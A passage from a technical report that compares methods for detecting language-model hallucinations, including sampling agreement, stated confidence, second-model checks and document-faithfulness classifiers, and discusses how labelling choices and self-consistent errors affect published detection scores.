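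where a nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and ln 10 = 2.30 if they all differed.

The entropy is 0.80 whether the user received the answer that came up seven times or the one that came up once. A score for the individual answer would distinguish them, because three of the ten answers disagree with the first and nine disagree with the second. Entropy is therefore more useful for deciding which questions a system shouldn't answer than for choosing between two answers to the same question.

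Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on five sets of questions, from trivia to biology and simple arithmetic. Semantic entropy computed with token probabilities had an average AUROC of 79.0%, and the discrete version did about as well. An entropy that treats every rewording as a different answer had an average of 69.1%.

The grouping step can easily go wrong. In one example, the question was when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers gave 1 October 1998 and others gave only 1998. The grouping model separated them, so the entropy was high even though the answers were compatible. The exact day wouldn't matter for most purposes, but it might for a legal deadline, so no grouping rule will suit every question.

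*From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) lists two further limitations. First, a small number of samples can miss some of the model's possible answers. If an answer has a 5% chance of coming up, ten samples will miss it 60% of the time and five samples 77% of the time. Statistical corrections can estimate how many meanings are missing. Second, sorting answers into separate groups discards degrees of similarity, so 1889 and 1890 count as no more alike than 1889 and 1750.

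Long answers are harder to compare, because two biographies of the same person may differ only in which facts they include. Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. They then drew three new answers to each question and computed the entropy across these answers and the original claim. This avoids penalizing a claim just because other biographies leave it out. The discrete version had a higher AUROC than asking the model whether each claim was true, though the test was small.

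### Similarity scores and stated confidence

Some methods measure how similar the answers are, rather than whether one implies another. Lexical similarity counts the words they share. BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words' meanings, so synonyms count as partial matches. The BERTScore variant of SelfCheckGPT finds the sentence in each sample most similar to the sentence being tested, averages these similarities over the samples and subtracts the average from 1.

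These scores take little compute, but two very similar sentences can still contradict each other. For example, "The tower was completed in 1889" and "The tower was completed in 1899" differ by a single digit. In the GPT-3 experiment, the BERTScore variant had the lowest AUC-PR of the five variants on the main task, at 82.0.

Asking the model how confident it is in its answer takes even less computation, because it requires one short extra call and no samples. Li and colleagues tested a version of this for their benchmark OpenHalDet. They gave the model the question and its own answer, and it returned a number between 0 and 1. The risk score is one minus this number.

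*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage, whether or not they are right. Scores this uniform can't rank answers well. If a model states 100% for every right answer and for 90% of its wrong ones, and a lower number for the rest, every answer with a lower number is wrong. The AUROC is still only 55%, because most comparisons between a right and a wrong answer end in a tie.

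Stated confidence seems to be a better guide to accuracy in reasoning models. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found a strong positive relationship between the two, and a stronger one in reasoning models than in others. The reasoning models also gave finer estimates, with 61.1% of their figures being multiples of five, compared with 91.4% for ordinary chat models. But on a set of questions with four levels of difficulty, overconfidence (average confidence minus accuracy) grew as the questions got harder.

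An overconfident model may still state lower confidence in answers that are more likely to be wrong, so its stated confidence can help detect errors even when it is far too high to give a good estimate of the error rate.

### How the methods compare in 2026

OpenHalDet is the broadest recent comparison of these methods, with datasets ranging from trivia and summaries to code and software tool use. Li and colleagues drew five samples per question and gave the same samples to every detector that needed them. The text-only methods had overall average AUROCs of about 61% to 68%, but they differed by more than the averages show.

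| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 58.0 | 63.8 | 59.5 | 61.8 |
| SelfCheckGPT, BERTScore | 69.3 | 71.9 | 59.3 | 60.4 |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment | 67.9 | 69.6 | 62.5 | 62.2 |
| Lexical similarity | 69.2 | 65.3 | 60.9 | 62.7 |

Li and colleagues conclude that comparing samples is generally more informative than stated confidence. That is true of the two Llama models, where the best sampling method beat stated confidence by 8 to 11 points. On both Qwen models, the lead was 3 points or less, and stated confidence slightly beat the BERTScore variant.

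The ranking of the methods may also change with model size. Li and colleagues ran a smaller test of Llama 3.3 70B on seven of the datasets, and stated confidence beat all three sampling methods on five. It averaged 70.7% across the seven, compared with 67.2% for the best sampling method, the BERTScore variant. With Llama 3.1 8B on the same datasets, the BERTScore variant had led by 73.7% to 68.5%.

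I don't put much weight on this result, because it comes from a single large model and some of the test sets are tiny. HumanEval has 164 programming problems, and Li and colleagues kept a fifth of each dataset for testing, which leaves about 33. But the result fits the evidence that more capable models state their confidence more informatively, and it is a reason to test both methods on the model in question before committing to sampling.

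The type of task matters at least as much as the method. With Llama 3.1 8B, the entailment variant of SelfCheckGPT scored 92.0% on trivia questions but 52.6% on problems that require applying a theorem, which is little better than guessing. With Qwen3 14B, lexical similarity scored 98.4% on one set of arithmetic problems and 66.4% on another. No family of detectors was best on every type of task. On Llama 3.2 3B, methods that use token probabilities had the highest average on multilingual questions, while those that use internal states did on scientific reasoning.

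Semantic entropy did surprisingly badly, with averages between 58% and 62%. Li and colleagues used the version with token probabilities, so this isn't a direct test of the text-only version. They also drew five samples instead of ten, used a different entailment model and included tasks such as writing code, where "same meaning" is hard to define. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap from the original 79%, but the benchmark doesn't separate their effects.

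*BEACON* (2026) also reports low scores on its own benchmark, with 59.5% for semantic entropy and 57.9% for the best of its approximations to SelfCheckGPT. A combination of 31 features, including semantic entropy and how stable the answer is when the question is reworded, reached 82.5%. That figure is from its best run, so a typical run would score somewhat lower, but it suggests that a single measure of agreement misses useful information.

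Small models wrote nearly all the answers in OpenHalDet, and its labels came from a judge model that could itself be wrong.

### When the labels favour the detector

Automatic labels can bias an evaluation as well as add noise. Many studies of detectors have labelled answers with ROUGE-L, which scores word overlap with a reference answer. It finds the longest sequence of words that the two texts share in the same order and combines precision and recall into an F1 score. A common rule labels an answer a hallucination if its score is below 0.3.

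Suppose the reference answer is "1889". The answer "The Eiffel Tower was completed in 1889" has seven words, one of which matches the reference, so its recall is 1, its precision is 1/7 and its F1 is 0.25. The rule labels this correct answer a hallucination. But if the reference is "31 March 1889", the wrong answer "31 March 1899" matches two of the three words, so its F1 is 0.67 and it passes.

*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) examined how this affects published results. Three people checked 200 answers, chosen to include many on which ROUGE and a judge model disagreed. Of the answers ROUGE had labelled as errors, 40% were wrong, compared with 74% of those the judge had labelled as errors. Both percentages would probably be higher on a random sample, but the gap between them is large.

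They then scored six detectors against both sets of labels. On a Mistral model's answers to real Google queries, perplexity (a measure based on token probabilities) had an AUROC of 85.2% under ROUGE labels and 58.4% under the judge's. Janiak and colleagues describe this as a 45.9% drop, but they divided the difference by the lower score. Dividing by the higher score, as is usual, gives 31%. Even that arguably understates the problem. Guessing gets an AUROC of 50%, so perplexity's lead over guessing shrank from 35 points to 8.

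Length is the likely cause. ROUGE penalizes long answers, as the Eiffel Tower example shows, so a detector that mostly responds to length will agree with it. Janiak and colleagues found that several detectors were strongly correlated with length. They also found that repeating an answer's sentences raised AUROC on the Google queries from 85.2% to as much as 96.4%, although it added no new facts.

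Answers that the judge labels wrong also tend to be longer, so length helps predict errors. When the prompt included example answers, the average length of the samples had an AUROC of 72.1% on a Llama model and 71.3% on Mistral, compared with 77.3% and 73.2% for semantic entropy. Evaluators should therefore check that an elaborate detector outperforms answer length before using it.

Semantic entropy held up better than most methods when the labels changed. Its average fell from 78.2% to 71.2% on Mistral but rose from 75.1% to 76.0% on Llama. Its original results for sentence-length answers don't depend on ROUGE either, since Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare those answers with the references.

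Replacing ROUGE with a judge doesn't solve the problem if the judge has the wrong instructions. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic labels with human ones for 900 answers. Even with the most favourable threshold, ROUGE-L's agreement with the human labels (Cohen's kappa) was between 0.40 and 0.48, compared with 0.81 between two people. The paper also tested judges with different instructions. When told to count any claim missing from the short reference answer as a hallucination, GPT-5.4 flagged 144 of the 147 correct answers from a Mistral model, which was usually one of the wordier models. When told to count only contradictions and false details as errors, it flagged 40. The same change reduced Claude Opus 4.7's count only from 28 to 24, so testing one judge gives little evidence of how another will behave.

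A detector's published AUROC therefore depends on who or what decided which answers were wrong. If a paper used word overlap to label the answers and didn't compare its detector with answer length as a baseline, I would largely disregard its score.

### Costs, and methods that need only one answer

Every sampling method multiplies the computation needed to generate answers, and comparing them can take even more. For the GPT-3 articles, which averaged eight sentences, the prompt variant of SelfCheckGPT with 20 samples requires 20 extra articles and an average of 160 calls to the checking model per article. With four samples, it requires four extra articles and an average of 32 calls. The entailment variant makes as many comparisons, but its classifier is small enough to need little computation, so Manakul and colleagues suggest it as the more practical choice.

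Semantic entropy with ten short answers needs at least 18 entailment checks if all the answers agree, and up to 90 if they all differ and the evaluator always checks both directions. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026), an audit of detectors for small models, used five samples instead of ten because its intended readers have a single consumer graphics card. Asking the model to state its confidence, by comparison, takes one call.

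Li and colleagues found that drawing more samples doesn't always give better results. On question answering, methods that used the probabilities or internal states from a single answer often did as well as those that sampled several answers, though sampling was more competitive on reasoning and code. A text-only evaluator can't use probabilities or internal states, so it can't use some newer methods either. For example, the method that Ermilova, Yakupova and colleagues (2026) propose in *A Statistical Measure of Trust in Generative AI* works from a single answer but needs the model's token probabilities and internal states.

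Wilson and Akrout (2026), in *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction*, do offer a single-answer method that uses only text. They pass the answer through a separate embedding model, which turns each token into a list of numbers, and treat the answer as a path through the space of these numbers. Beforehand, they fit two linear models that predict the next point on the path from the current one, the first from correct answers and the second from hallucinated ones. A new answer gets the score

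ΔE = (prediction error of the hallucination model) − (prediction error of the correct-answer model)

A low score means the path looks more like the paths of hallucinated answers, and the evaluator flags answers that score below a threshold. Once the two models are ready, the method needs no samples or searches. Wilson and Akrout report that it matched or beat methods that use more computation on three benchmarks.

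To achieve this saving, the method needs labelled examples, which SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy don't. Wilson and Akrout used 2,000 entries to fit the models for one benchmark, and 206 of the 238 GPT-3 biographies for another, which left only 32 for testing. They also chose the threshold that maximized each reported F1 score, so those scores are probably optimistic. More fundamentally, the method can learn how hallucinated answers in its training examples tend to be written, but it doesn't look up facts, so it may miss an error such as 1899 for 1889, which barely changes the style of a sentence.

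## Errors that the model repeats every time

Agreement between samples measures how certain a model is, not whether its answer is true. It helps find errors only because models tend to be less certain when they are wrong.

A model can give the same false answer consistently. If most of its training text repeats a popular misconception, the model may state the misconception as consistently as it would a fact. It may also misinterpret a question in the same way each time. Drawing more samples won't expose either error, because every sample comes from the same model and the same prompt.

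*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured how well agreement among a model's answers predicts correctness on hard questions. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course drew 50 samples per question from models in the GPT-4.1 family. On GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer in those cases was wrong 48% of the time. The error rate over all cases was 52%, so high agreement barely lowered the risk of error. Agreement was more informative for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, whose error rate was 48% over all cases and 36% when agreement was high. These models don't reason at length before answering, so the figures may not apply to models that do.

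### Self-consistent errors

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if the model gives a wrong answer with the same meaning every time. They first took the model's greedy answer, the one it produces when it always picks the most probable token. If that answer was wrong, they drew 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5 and used an entailment model to compare meanings. If even one sample differed in meaning, they classified the error as inconsistent.

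Whether an error counts as repeated every time depends on the number of samples and the temperature. If each sample has a 95% chance of repeating the wrong answer, all 15 samples will repeat it 46% of the time. At 99% they will do so 86% of the time, and at 90% only 21%. A temperature of 0.5 makes agreement more likely than a temperature of 1 because it squares the token probabilities before rescaling them, so an 80–20 choice between two tokens becomes roughly 94–6.

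Tan and colleagues counted both kinds of error on science questions from SciQ and trivia questions from TriviaQA. They tested five Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and four Llama 3.1 and 3.2 models with 1 to 70 billion. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. The comparison covers only two model families from 2024, so it can't show whether the pattern holds for the largest models of 2026.

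They then tested detectors on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For each model and dataset, they built one test set in which every error was self-consistent and another in which every error was inconsistent. Each set had equal numbers of errors and right answers. The table gives the range of AUROC over the eight combinations of model and dataset.

| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
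|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 82–92% | 36–54% |
| Average token probability | 65–86% | 46–63% |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 67–85% | 53–75% |
| Classifier trained on internal states | 86–96% | 75–86% |

Semantic entropy measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning. It did no better than guessing at detecting self-consistent errors, largely because Tan and colleagues selected those errors for agreement between samples. It can even do worse than guessing, because some correct answers vary between samples and so get higher risk scores than the errors.

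The last two rows are more informative because neither method uses agreement. Both did worse on self-consistent errors but still beat guessing. The third method used the probability that the model gave to "true". A text-only evaluator can't always see that probability, but asking the model to state its confidence is a rough substitute. An evaluator who already draws samples therefore has some reason to ask for the model's confidence too.

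### The ceiling on sampling methods

Let c be the share of errors that are self-consistent, and let s be the method's sensitivity on the other errors. If the method finds none of the self-consistent ones, then

overall sensitivity = (1 − c) × s

If 40% of errors are self-consistent and a sampling method finds 80% of the rest, it finds 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of all errors. A perfect sampling method would find 60%. Drawing more samples can raise the 80% figure and may turn up a rare answer that differs from the others, but it can't detect an error that the model makes every time.

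Suppose a model gives 200 wrong answers in 1,000 and the same figures apply. The method finds 96 errors and misses 104. Even with no false alarms, 11.5% of the 904 answers that pass are wrong, and the model repeats 80 of the 104 missed errors in every sample. Users may trust these errors more after seeing that the answers passed a consistency check.

The ceiling falls if a better model makes fewer inconsistent errors but just as many self-consistent ones. Suppose the next version of this model still makes 80 self-consistent errors but only 40 others. The share c rises from 40% to 67%, and the same method becomes less useful because it now finds only 27% of all errors.

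A high published AUROC can hide poor detection of errors that the model repeats every time. AUROC is an average over wrong answers, so if the set of right answers is the same, a detector that scores 90% on inconsistent errors and 45% on self-consistent ones will score 72% overall when 40% of the errors are self-consistent, and 81% when 20% are. Papers seldom report this share for their test sets.

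In Ding's GPQA results, about 71% of GPT-4.1's wrong majority answers had at least 80% agreement. That threshold is looser than Tan and colleagues' criterion, and the questions are unusually hard, but the result suggests that 40% isn't an extreme value for c. An evaluator who flagged only answers with less than 80% agreement would have found about 29% of these errors.

### Rephrasing the question

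*From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed, 2026) calls these errors "stubborn hallucinations" and detects them by adding noise to the model's input and measuring how its gradients change. Gradients show how small changes to the model's parameters would affect its output, and computing them requires a copy of the model. An evaluator without a copy has to change the question or ask a different model instead.

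Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SAC3*, did both. In one of their examples, GPT-3.5 repeatedly denied that 3691 is prime, usually claiming that it was divisible by 7 and 13. When they asked "Can 3691 only be divided by 1 and 3691?", the model correctly said that it was prime.

Their method has a language model write ten rewordings of the original question, then discards any that change its meaning. The evaluated model answers each remaining question. A language model then compares each new question and answer with the original pair, and the risk score is the share of pairs that don't match. The comparison has to include the questions because rewording can reverse the right answer. For example, "yes" to "Is 3691 prime?" means the same as "no" to "Does 3691 have a factor other than 1 and itself?"

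Rephrasing raised AUROC from 65.9% for ordinary resampling to 99.4% on questions about prime numbers, and from 56.1% to 99.7% on questions about whether there had ever been a US senator who represented a given state and attended a given college. These results are weak evidence about ordinary use, because the right answer was "yes" to every question about primes and "no" to every question about senators, and Zhang and colleagues wrote the wrong answers themselves. On two datasets of open questions, where GPT-3.5 had produced the wrong answers, the gains were about 7 points, from 74.2% to 81.3% and from 70.5% to 77.2%.

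Rephrasing can expose an error that depends on the wording, but a model that has learned a false date will probably give it however the question is worded. Ding's study, in which participants wrote their own prompts, offers some evidence of this. GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for at least one participant on 50% of the GPQA questions, and for every participant who asked the question on 28%. The second figure would probably be lower with more participants, since only two or three people asked each question on average.

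An easy way to rephrase a multiple-choice question is to shuffle its options. Ding did this with 48 questions, and GPT-4.1's majority answer kept the same content under every ordering for only 56% of them. Some of the agreement between its samples was therefore on the option's letter rather than its content.

### Asking a different model

A second model learned from partly different data, so it may not share the first model's mistake. The evaluator can ask both models the question and flag the answer if they disagree. Disagreement shows that at least one model is wrong, but not which one, so a second model that often errs will cause many false alarms. If the second model often declines to answer, the evaluator will miss many false answers. In Zhang and colleagues' senator test, two small open models declined so many questions that checking against them alone caught only 21% and 46% of the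 false answers.

Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Verify when Uncertain*, estimated how much a second model can add. They drew ten samples per question and scored how strongly each answer implied each of the others. They trained a neural network on these scores and on labels of right and wrong, to approximate the best result any method could get from agreement alone. The best existing methods already came close to this limit. Adding a second model's answers raised the limit, even when the second model was weaker. With Llama 3 70B as the second model, the largest gains in AUROC averaged 7 to 10 points, depending on the dataset.

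To save computation, Xue and colleagues also propose a two-stage version that consults the second model only when the first model's samples show moderate agreement. It kept 95% of the gain with 13.5% to 28% fewer calls to the second model. But it doesn't check answers with very high agreement, which include the self-consistent errors. An evaluator who wants to catch these errors would need to run the second model on at least some of those answers.

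The second model doesn't have to write an answer of its own. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, have it read the first model's answer and measure how surprising it finds each token:

cross-model perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ ln p_t)

Here T is the number of tokens in the answer, and p_t is the probability that the second model assigns to token t. The score is 2 if every token has a probability of 0.5, and 100 if every token has a probability of 0.01. The method needs token probabilities only from the second model, which can be any open model that the evaluator runs.

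On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, this score had an average AUROC of 73%, compared with 59% for the entropy of the first model's own token probabilities. Its highest AUROC was 89.6%, when Qwen2.5 7B read OLMo 7B's answers. For that pair, the entropy of OLMo's probabilities was no better than guessing. On TriviaQA, the first model's own probabilities sometimes predicted errors better than the score did. Gorbett and Jana note that having the second model write its own answer gives a higher AUROC but takes 10 to 100 times as much computation.

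Most evidence from newer models comes from tasks other than answering factual questions. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) reports that on visual tasks, such as choosing where to click on a screen, a second call to the same model repeated 64% to 83% of its errors. In one test, asking GPT-6.1 again caught 4 of its 23 errors, while asking a different model caught 14. But the different model also disagreed with more of the right answers. When both checks accepted the same share of items (93.1%), asking GPT-6.1 again caught 6 errors and asking the different model caught 9, a much smaller gap.

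### Do different models make the same mistakes?

A second model can expose an error only if it doesn't make the same one, and two studies seem to disagree about how often models share errors. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one multiple-choice leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on the first leaderboard, where random choices among the wrong options would have matched 33% of the time. On the second, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different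 companies.

Tan and colleagues' denominator includes questions that the second model answered correctly, while Kim and colleagues' includes only questions that both models answered incorrectly. In an invented example, model A makes 100 self-consistent errors. Model B answers 70 of those questions correctly and 30 incorrectly. On 18 of the 30 it gives the same wrong answer as A, and on ten of those 18 it does so in every sample. The overlap is 18/30, or 60%, by Kim and colleagues' measure and 10/100, or 10%, by Tan and colleagues' measure.

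An evaluator who asks model B once needs neither figure but the share of A's errors that B repeats, here 18%. It is the product of two numbers:

share missed = P(B is wrong, given that A is wrong) × P(same answer, given that both are wrong)

The first number depends heavily on how accurate B is. If B were wrong on 80 of the 100 questions instead of 30 and still matched A on 60% of those, it would miss 48 errors. Llama 3.1 70B is much larger than Qwen2.5 14B, which probably helps explain the low figure of 9.6%. An evaluator checking the strongest available model can't choose a much better one, and should expect more overlap.

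In the earlier example, sampling found 48% of all errors. A second model that exposed 82% of the self-consistent errors would raise the total to about 81%, a large improvement, though this calculation does not account for false alarms.

Multiple-choice tests probably exaggerate the overlap between models' errors. Two models that both answer incorrectly have only a few wrong options to choose from, and test writers try to make some of them tempting. An open question allows many more wrong answers. Answer keys also contain mistakes, and when the key is wrong, two models that both give the true answer are counted as sharing an error. This may contribute to the higher agreement between accurate models, because questions with wrong keys make up a larger share of their apparent errors.

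Ding found a similar overlap between newer models in a small test with 46 GPQA questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 and chose the same wrong option on ten. Their preferences for particular letters would account for about five matches. With Claude Opus 4.7, six of 12 matched, which could be chance. On six questions, all four models in the test (the other was Claude Haiku 4.5) were wrong. On one of these, they all chose D where the answer key has B, which may well be an error in the key.

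Tan and colleagues' own remedy uses the low overlap they found. It feeds the first model's answer to a second model, and a trained classifier predicts from the second model's internal states whether the answer is wrong. The full method combines this with a classifier on the first model's internal states, which an outside evaluator can't see. But on Qwen2.5 7B's self-consistent errors in SciQ, a classifier that used only Llama 3.1 70B's internal states had an AUROC of 87.4%, almost as high as the combination's 87.9% and above the 82.5% for Qwen's own states. An evaluator with an open second model and enough labelled answers to train the classifier could therefore use the second model's states alone to check a closed model's answers.

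### When detection is impossible

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) prove in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* that, under certain conditions, no automatic detector can succeed. In their setting, a "world" is a set of true statements. The detector has a list of possible worlds and can check whether a statement is true in each of them, but doesn't know which one is real. It receives true statements from the real one at a time, and every true statement eventually appears. It can also check whether the model would ever produce a given statement.

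After each step, the detector outputs a verdict on whether the model ever produces a false statement. It succeeds if, from some step onward, its verdict is always correct. The theorem shows that a detector can succeed for every world on the list if and only if an algorithm could identify the real world from true statements alone. Earlier work in learning theory had shown that such identification is possible only for very limited lists.

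Suppose a model can produce an endless series of statements. In one possible world they are all true. In each of the others, only those before some cut-off are true, and the cut-off differs from world to world. A detector that has seen the first hundred true statements can't tell whether the next one is false or is true but hasn't appeared yet. An adversary who controls the order of the examples can stop the detector from ever settling on the right verdict.

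The result reverses if the detector also receives a list of false statements labelled as false. It then only has to check whether the model would produce any of them. Every false statement eventually appears on the list, so if the model would produce one, the detector will find it.

The theorem's impossibility result holds even if the detector has unlimited time and computing power and its examples contain no mistakes. But it doesn't rule out most of what evaluators want, because it concerns whether a model would ever say anything false, not whether a particular answer is wrong or how often answers are wrong. A detector could find 90% of errors without contradicting the theorem, and Karbasi and colleagues leave open whether a detector could tell if the hallucination rate exceeds a threshold. The setting has no prompts and treats the model's output as a set, so a statement the model makes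 in every sample counts the same as one it makes once in a million samples. The theorem therefore can't explain why sampling misses self-consistent errors. It does give evaluators a practical reason to collect labelled errors.

### Adding outside evidence

A search for evidence can expose an error that the model repeats every time, because the evidence doesn't depend on the model. Su and colleagues found that the two families of methods tend to fail on different answers, and they also tested combinations of the two. They used answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B to six sets of questions, and took their evidence from Wikipedia.

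One combination averages two risk scores. The first comes from a language model that checks the answer against retrieved passages, and the second from the entropy of the evaluated model's token probabilities. The combination's AUROC averaged 71.6% over the 12 pairs of model and question set, compared with 65.1% for the evidence check alone and 68.8% for entropy alone.

A pipeline did better, averaging 75.8% compared with 69.0% for the best single method. It accepts the evidence check's verdict if the passages support or contradict the answer, and uses the model's own uncertainty only if they do neither. The pipeline beat the best single method in seven of the 12 cases and was no better than guessing in one, so Su and colleagues overstate their results when they describe the combined methods as consistently better than every individual one.

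All the combinations tested in the study used the evaluated model's token probabilities or internal states, so none was a black-box method. A text-only evaluator could use agreement between samples instead, though the study doesn't show how well this would work. When the search found nothing, a self-consistent error would still look like a confident right answer, as it does with sampling alone.

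## Checking an answer against the document it was given

A search for evidence can miss the relevant passage. This risk doesn't arise when the evaluator already has the document the model worked from, such as a report the model summarized or a refund policy a chatbot answered a question about. The evaluator then only has to decide whether the document supports each statement. This tests faithfulness to the document, so a model is not penalized for repeating the document's mistakes.

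The task is still harder than it looks. In an example from *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024), a summary of an interview says that some airlines blame weather and labour problems, "but experts disagree". The expert in the transcript disputes the labour explanation but accepts the weather one. A checker has to split the statement into its parts and combine remarks by two speakers to notice that half of it has no support.

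### Small classifiers and prompted judges

Evaluators use two kinds of tool for this. One is a small classifier that takes a document and a statement and scores how well the document supports the statement, much like the entailment models that SelfCheckGPT uses. The other is a judge model, which gets the document, the answer and written instructions.

MiniCheck is a classifier of the first kind. Human-labelled errors are scarce, so Tang and colleagues generated training examples in two ways. In one procedure, a language model splits a human-written claim into single facts and, for each fact, writes two sentences that support it only when combined. It then writes one document that uses all of these sentences and so supports the claim, and another that leaves one out and so doesn't. The other procedure starts from real documents and deletes one sentence at a time to find out which statements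 lose their support.

Tang and colleagues tested MiniCheck on ten datasets with human labels, using balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. Guessing gets 50%. The best version of MiniCheck, with 770 million parameters, got 74.7%, and GPT-4 got 75.3%. Checking all 13,000 test items cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4. But neither did very well, since a balanced accuracy of 75% corresponds to a Youden's J of only 0.5, the same as the mediocre invented judge at the start of this report.

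The best-known classifier is HHEM, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model, from Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting and correcting hallucinations. HHEM gives each summary a score from 0 to 1, and Vectara counts anything below 0.5 as a hallucination. The most useful evidence about it comes from *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed paper by Vectara staff and academic co-authors, who are frank about HHEM's weaknesses. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means giving a model retrieved documents to answer from.) The paper compared classifiers and judges on four datasets of summaries. The open version of HHEM had an average balanced accuracy of 65.8% when grading whole summaries. GPT-4o scored highest, at 77.4%, and Llama 3.1 8B, a judge about 70 times the size of HHEM, scored below 59%.

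The benefit of splitting text into claims before checking it also varies. Splitting summaries this way raised HHEM's balanced accuracy from 52.6% to 66.7% on FaithBench, the hardest of the four datasets. In Tang and colleagues' tests, splitting sentences into single facts barely changed GPT-4's accuracy, slightly lowered MiniCheck's, and required two to four times as many checks.

A classifier needs so little compute that an evaluator can run it on every answer, but it returns a number without a reason. An LLM judge can quote the passage it relied on, and the evaluator can change the judge's labelling rule by editing the prompt.

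### One summary, several verdicts

The labelling rule can matter as much as the tool. Suppose the museum corrects its leaflet, which now says only that the Eiffel Tower stands in Paris and dates from 1889. A model summarises it in three sentences: "The Eiffel Tower stands in Paris. It dates from 1899. Its frame is wrought iron." The leaflet supports the first sentence and contradicts the second. The third is true but isn't in the leaflet.

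MiniCheck has only two labels, supported and unsupported, and counts contradictions as unsupported. One of the judge prompts for FACTS Grounding, a Google benchmark, separates contradictions from unsupported statements and rules out the use of world knowledge unless it is trivial. FaithBench's annotators did use world knowledge. They called a problem "benign" if the added information was true, "unwanted" if the information contradicted the document or had no support anywhere, and "questionable" if they couldn't tell.

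| Rule | Stands in Paris | Dates from 1899 | Wrought iron |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | Supported | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| FACTS Grounding prompt | Supported | Contradictory | Unsupported |
| FaithBench | Consistent | Unwanted | Benign |

This summary contains an error under all three rules. If the model leaves out the sentence with the wrong date, the summary still contains an error under MiniCheck's rule and the FACTS prompt. Under FaithBench's labels, the verdict depends on how the evaluator treats benign additions. The original FaithBench evaluation grouped them with consistent summaries, while Tamber and colleagues left them out of their comparison of detectors.

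The choice makes a large difference on real summaries. FaithBench has 750 of them, and by majority label 396 are unwanted, 67 questionable, 84 benign and 203 consistent. The hallucination rate is 53% if only unwanted summaries count and 73% if questionable and benign ones count too. Both rates are far higher than a user would normally see, because FaithBench selected articles on which automatic detectors often disagreed.

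### FACTS Grounding

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extended this kind of test beyond summaries. Each of its 1,719 prompts combines a document of up to 32,000 tokens with a human-written request, such as a question about a court ruling, and an instruction to answer only from the document. An answer passes if the document supports every claim that needs support, and fails otherwise.

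Three judges, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, graded every answer. Jacovi and colleagues used several because judges tend to favour their own output, and these three rated their own answers about 3% higher on average than other models' answers. The benchmark score is the average of the three judges' pass rates. Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 91.4% of Gemini 1.5 Flash's answers to the public prompts, Claude passed 84.9% and GPT-4o passed 82.0%. This spread is wider than the gaps between many neighbouring models on the leaderboard.

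Averaging across judges reduces the effect of one judge's bias, but it can't remove an error they all share. Jacovi and colleagues tried seven prompts per judge on about 400 human-labeled answers and kept the best prompt for each judge. The judges still passed between 32% and 56% of the answers that people had found unsupported.

A model could also get a high score by saying almost nothing. Asked why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, it might reply, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The document supports this, but the answer doesn't tell the user why revenue fell. The judges therefore also decide whether each answer properly addresses the request. If it doesn't, it counts as inaccurate. In the original benchmark, all three judges had to agree to disqualify an answer, so that the rule affected only the worst answers. The rule lowered scores by 1%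 to 5% and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second. Because of this rule, the benchmark's failure rate includes answers that don't properly address the request as well as hallucinations.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) combined the benchmark with tests of answering from memory, using a search engine and answering questions about images. The overall score is the average of the four accuracies. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) explain in *The FACTS Leaderboard* that the grounding test kept its prompts but got two new judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, and a revised judge prompt. The best score was 83.6% on the original version and 74.2% on the new one, but this isn't evidence that models got worse, because the judges changed.

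The new judges make many mistakes too. Cheng and colleagues tested them on 320 answers, of which people had found 68 unsupported. The published precision and recall imply these counts:

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported answers flagged, of 68 | 33 | 46 |
| Supported answers wrongly flagged, of 252 | 42 | 69 |
| Share of all answers flagged | 23% | 36% |

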